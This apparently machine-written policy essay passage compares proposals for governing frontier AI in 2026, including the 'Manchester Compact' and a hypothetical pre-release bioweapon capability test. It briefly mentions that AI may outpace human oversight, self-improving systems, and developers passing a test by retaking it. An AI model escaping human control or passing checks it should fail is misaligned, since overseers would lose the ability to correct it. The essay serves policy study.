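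Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In *Statement* (2026), he welcomed the week's appeals but called for much more. He said every country should immediately require companies to get a license before they develop or release an AI system. Executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. Governments would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets and halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself.

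These demands add the enforcement that the leaders left out. They also put most of the burden on national governments, which can act without waiting for a UN institution. The licensing proposal still depends on specialists, because Aguirre wants companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister two months later that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If that is right, a regulator who took the guarantee literally could not license any frontier model. Aguirre might accept that result, but few of the leaders who signed the call have said they would.

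### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the September call, but it was preparing its own plan. The day after the call's launch, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the prime minister would use the presidency to broker an agreement and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Not signing a call that the United States and China had not signed may have helped Britain present itself this way, though its absence may also have been a matter of timing.

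On November 30, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and outlined what it would contain. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth guardrail is broader and covers both beneficial uses, such as medicine, and keeping AI away from "bad actors."

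The division of labor is clearer here than in the September call. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives governments a draft to discuss. Leaders would negotiate the compact during 2027. At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, where he can settle disputes between departments. Britain's Budget put another £500 million into a package that has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

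The announcement also shows how quickly a specialist finding can reach a leader. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director wrote to Burnham on November 29, according to Faisal. Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day and used its warning in Parliament. De Zoete had earlier been a main author of the Oxford Martin memo. The episode fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence, but it also depended on a willing prime minister, since no rule required Burnham to publish the letter or act on it.

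Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a Politico analysis. Brown's London summit that April turned a loose forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board. Leaders asked the board to work with the International Monetary Fund to monitor their promises, and to report to finance ministers in November. Burnham's plan similarly begins with technical standards. However, Brown's guests were in the middle of a financial collapse and were strengthening regulation that most of their countries already had.

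The G20 includes the United States and China, which the September call lacked. It works by consensus, so either country can block a deal. Enikos lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Singapore and Kenya belong to the Network but not to the G20, so they would need an invitation. AI companies are not members either, and Burnham has been talking to their heads separately.

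Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that companies would prefer a single set of rules to twenty. But other governments may wonder why they should accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on anyone. Passing a law first would be convincing because it would take Burnham time and lose him some goodwill from industry.

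### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | What survives a change of government | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules, from 2009 | Leaders set the task; supervisors wrote the rules | 14 months to agree, three more years to apply | National laws and the Basel Committee | Any G20 leader, then national lawmakers |
| AI summits as they run now | The host | 26 months from Seoul's request to a first testing guide | Work that the institutes pay for themselves | The next host |
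| Oxford Martin proposal | Track 1 countries, with the host approving the results | A decision each year, with a meeting in between | The core team and the shared roadmap | The host, or a major power that stays away |
| September 2026 call | Each government, and UN members for a new institution | No date | The text, which binds nobody | Any major power, by not joining |
| Manchester Compact | G20 leaders, from a British draft | A deal in 2027, if Britain keeps to its plan | The British institute, if later governments fund it; any national laws | Any G20 member |

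The Oxford Martin proposal would do the most to keep work going between summits, and the Manchester Compact has the best chance of an early decision that includes the United States and China. The two could be combined. If the G20 agreed on standards in 2027, the Geneva summit and its successors could check each year whether governments were applying them. Without the summits, that job would fall to the next G20 president, who could drop it.

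### A common test before release

Suppose G20 leaders agreed that developers must test every frontier model before release to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The leaders would choose which danger to test for, set a deadline and fund the work. They would also have to decide which models the rule covered. Governments often base this on the amount of computing used to train a model, because nobody knows its abilities until after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

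Specialists would then write the test. Suppose it has 200 tasks and a model fails if it completes more than 40. A dangerous model that would complete 22 percent of all such tasks has about a 28 percent chance of passing, because it may happen to get tasks it is bad at. A safer model that would complete 18 percent has about a 20 percent chance of failing. With 2,000 tasks and a limit of 400, each kind of error becomes rarer than 2 percent.

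These numbers are invented, but they show which decisions have to go back to the leaders. One is whether to fund a larger test, since experts in biological weapons are scarce and writing ten times as many tasks might cost ten times as much. Another is whether a company may try again, and ministers would have to deal with the company that wanted to. Technicians can calculate the risk for them. If the company could retake the 200-task test with fresh tasks, the dangerous model would pass within three attempts about 62 percent of the time, even if the company changed nothing.

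National regulators would handle enforcement. Belfield calls the last step "release gate regulation." If independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, a regulator could refuse to authorize it. The regulator could also order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Most G20 governments have no such gate. The executive order that arranges early access for American testers rules out licensing, and Britain is waiting for an international deal. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model and fine the developer if it refuses, but it does not issue permits before release. China requires a security assessment before a company opens a chatbot to the public, and much of that assessment focuses on political content. A failing score could therefore keep a model off the market in one country but have no legal effect in another.

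Only lawmakers and heads of government can close this gap. Each country could pass its own release law tied to the common test, or a group of countries could refuse to let in models that failed it, as Aguirre suggests. Belfield's stronger version would bar countries without approved regulation from importing the most advanced chips. That would give governments a powerful reason to join, but it depends on the United States, which designs most of those chips, and on frontier AI continuing to need them in huge numbers.

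A release test would also miss any model that a company kept for its own use. Burnham told Parliament that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months," according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company could build such a system without selling it. Belfield proposes risk assessments before a large training run begins, with regulators eventually gaining the power to refuse permission. Because there would be no model to test yet, specialists could offer only a forecast based on earlier models, and the government would have to use that forecast to decide whether to stop a project worth billions of dollars.
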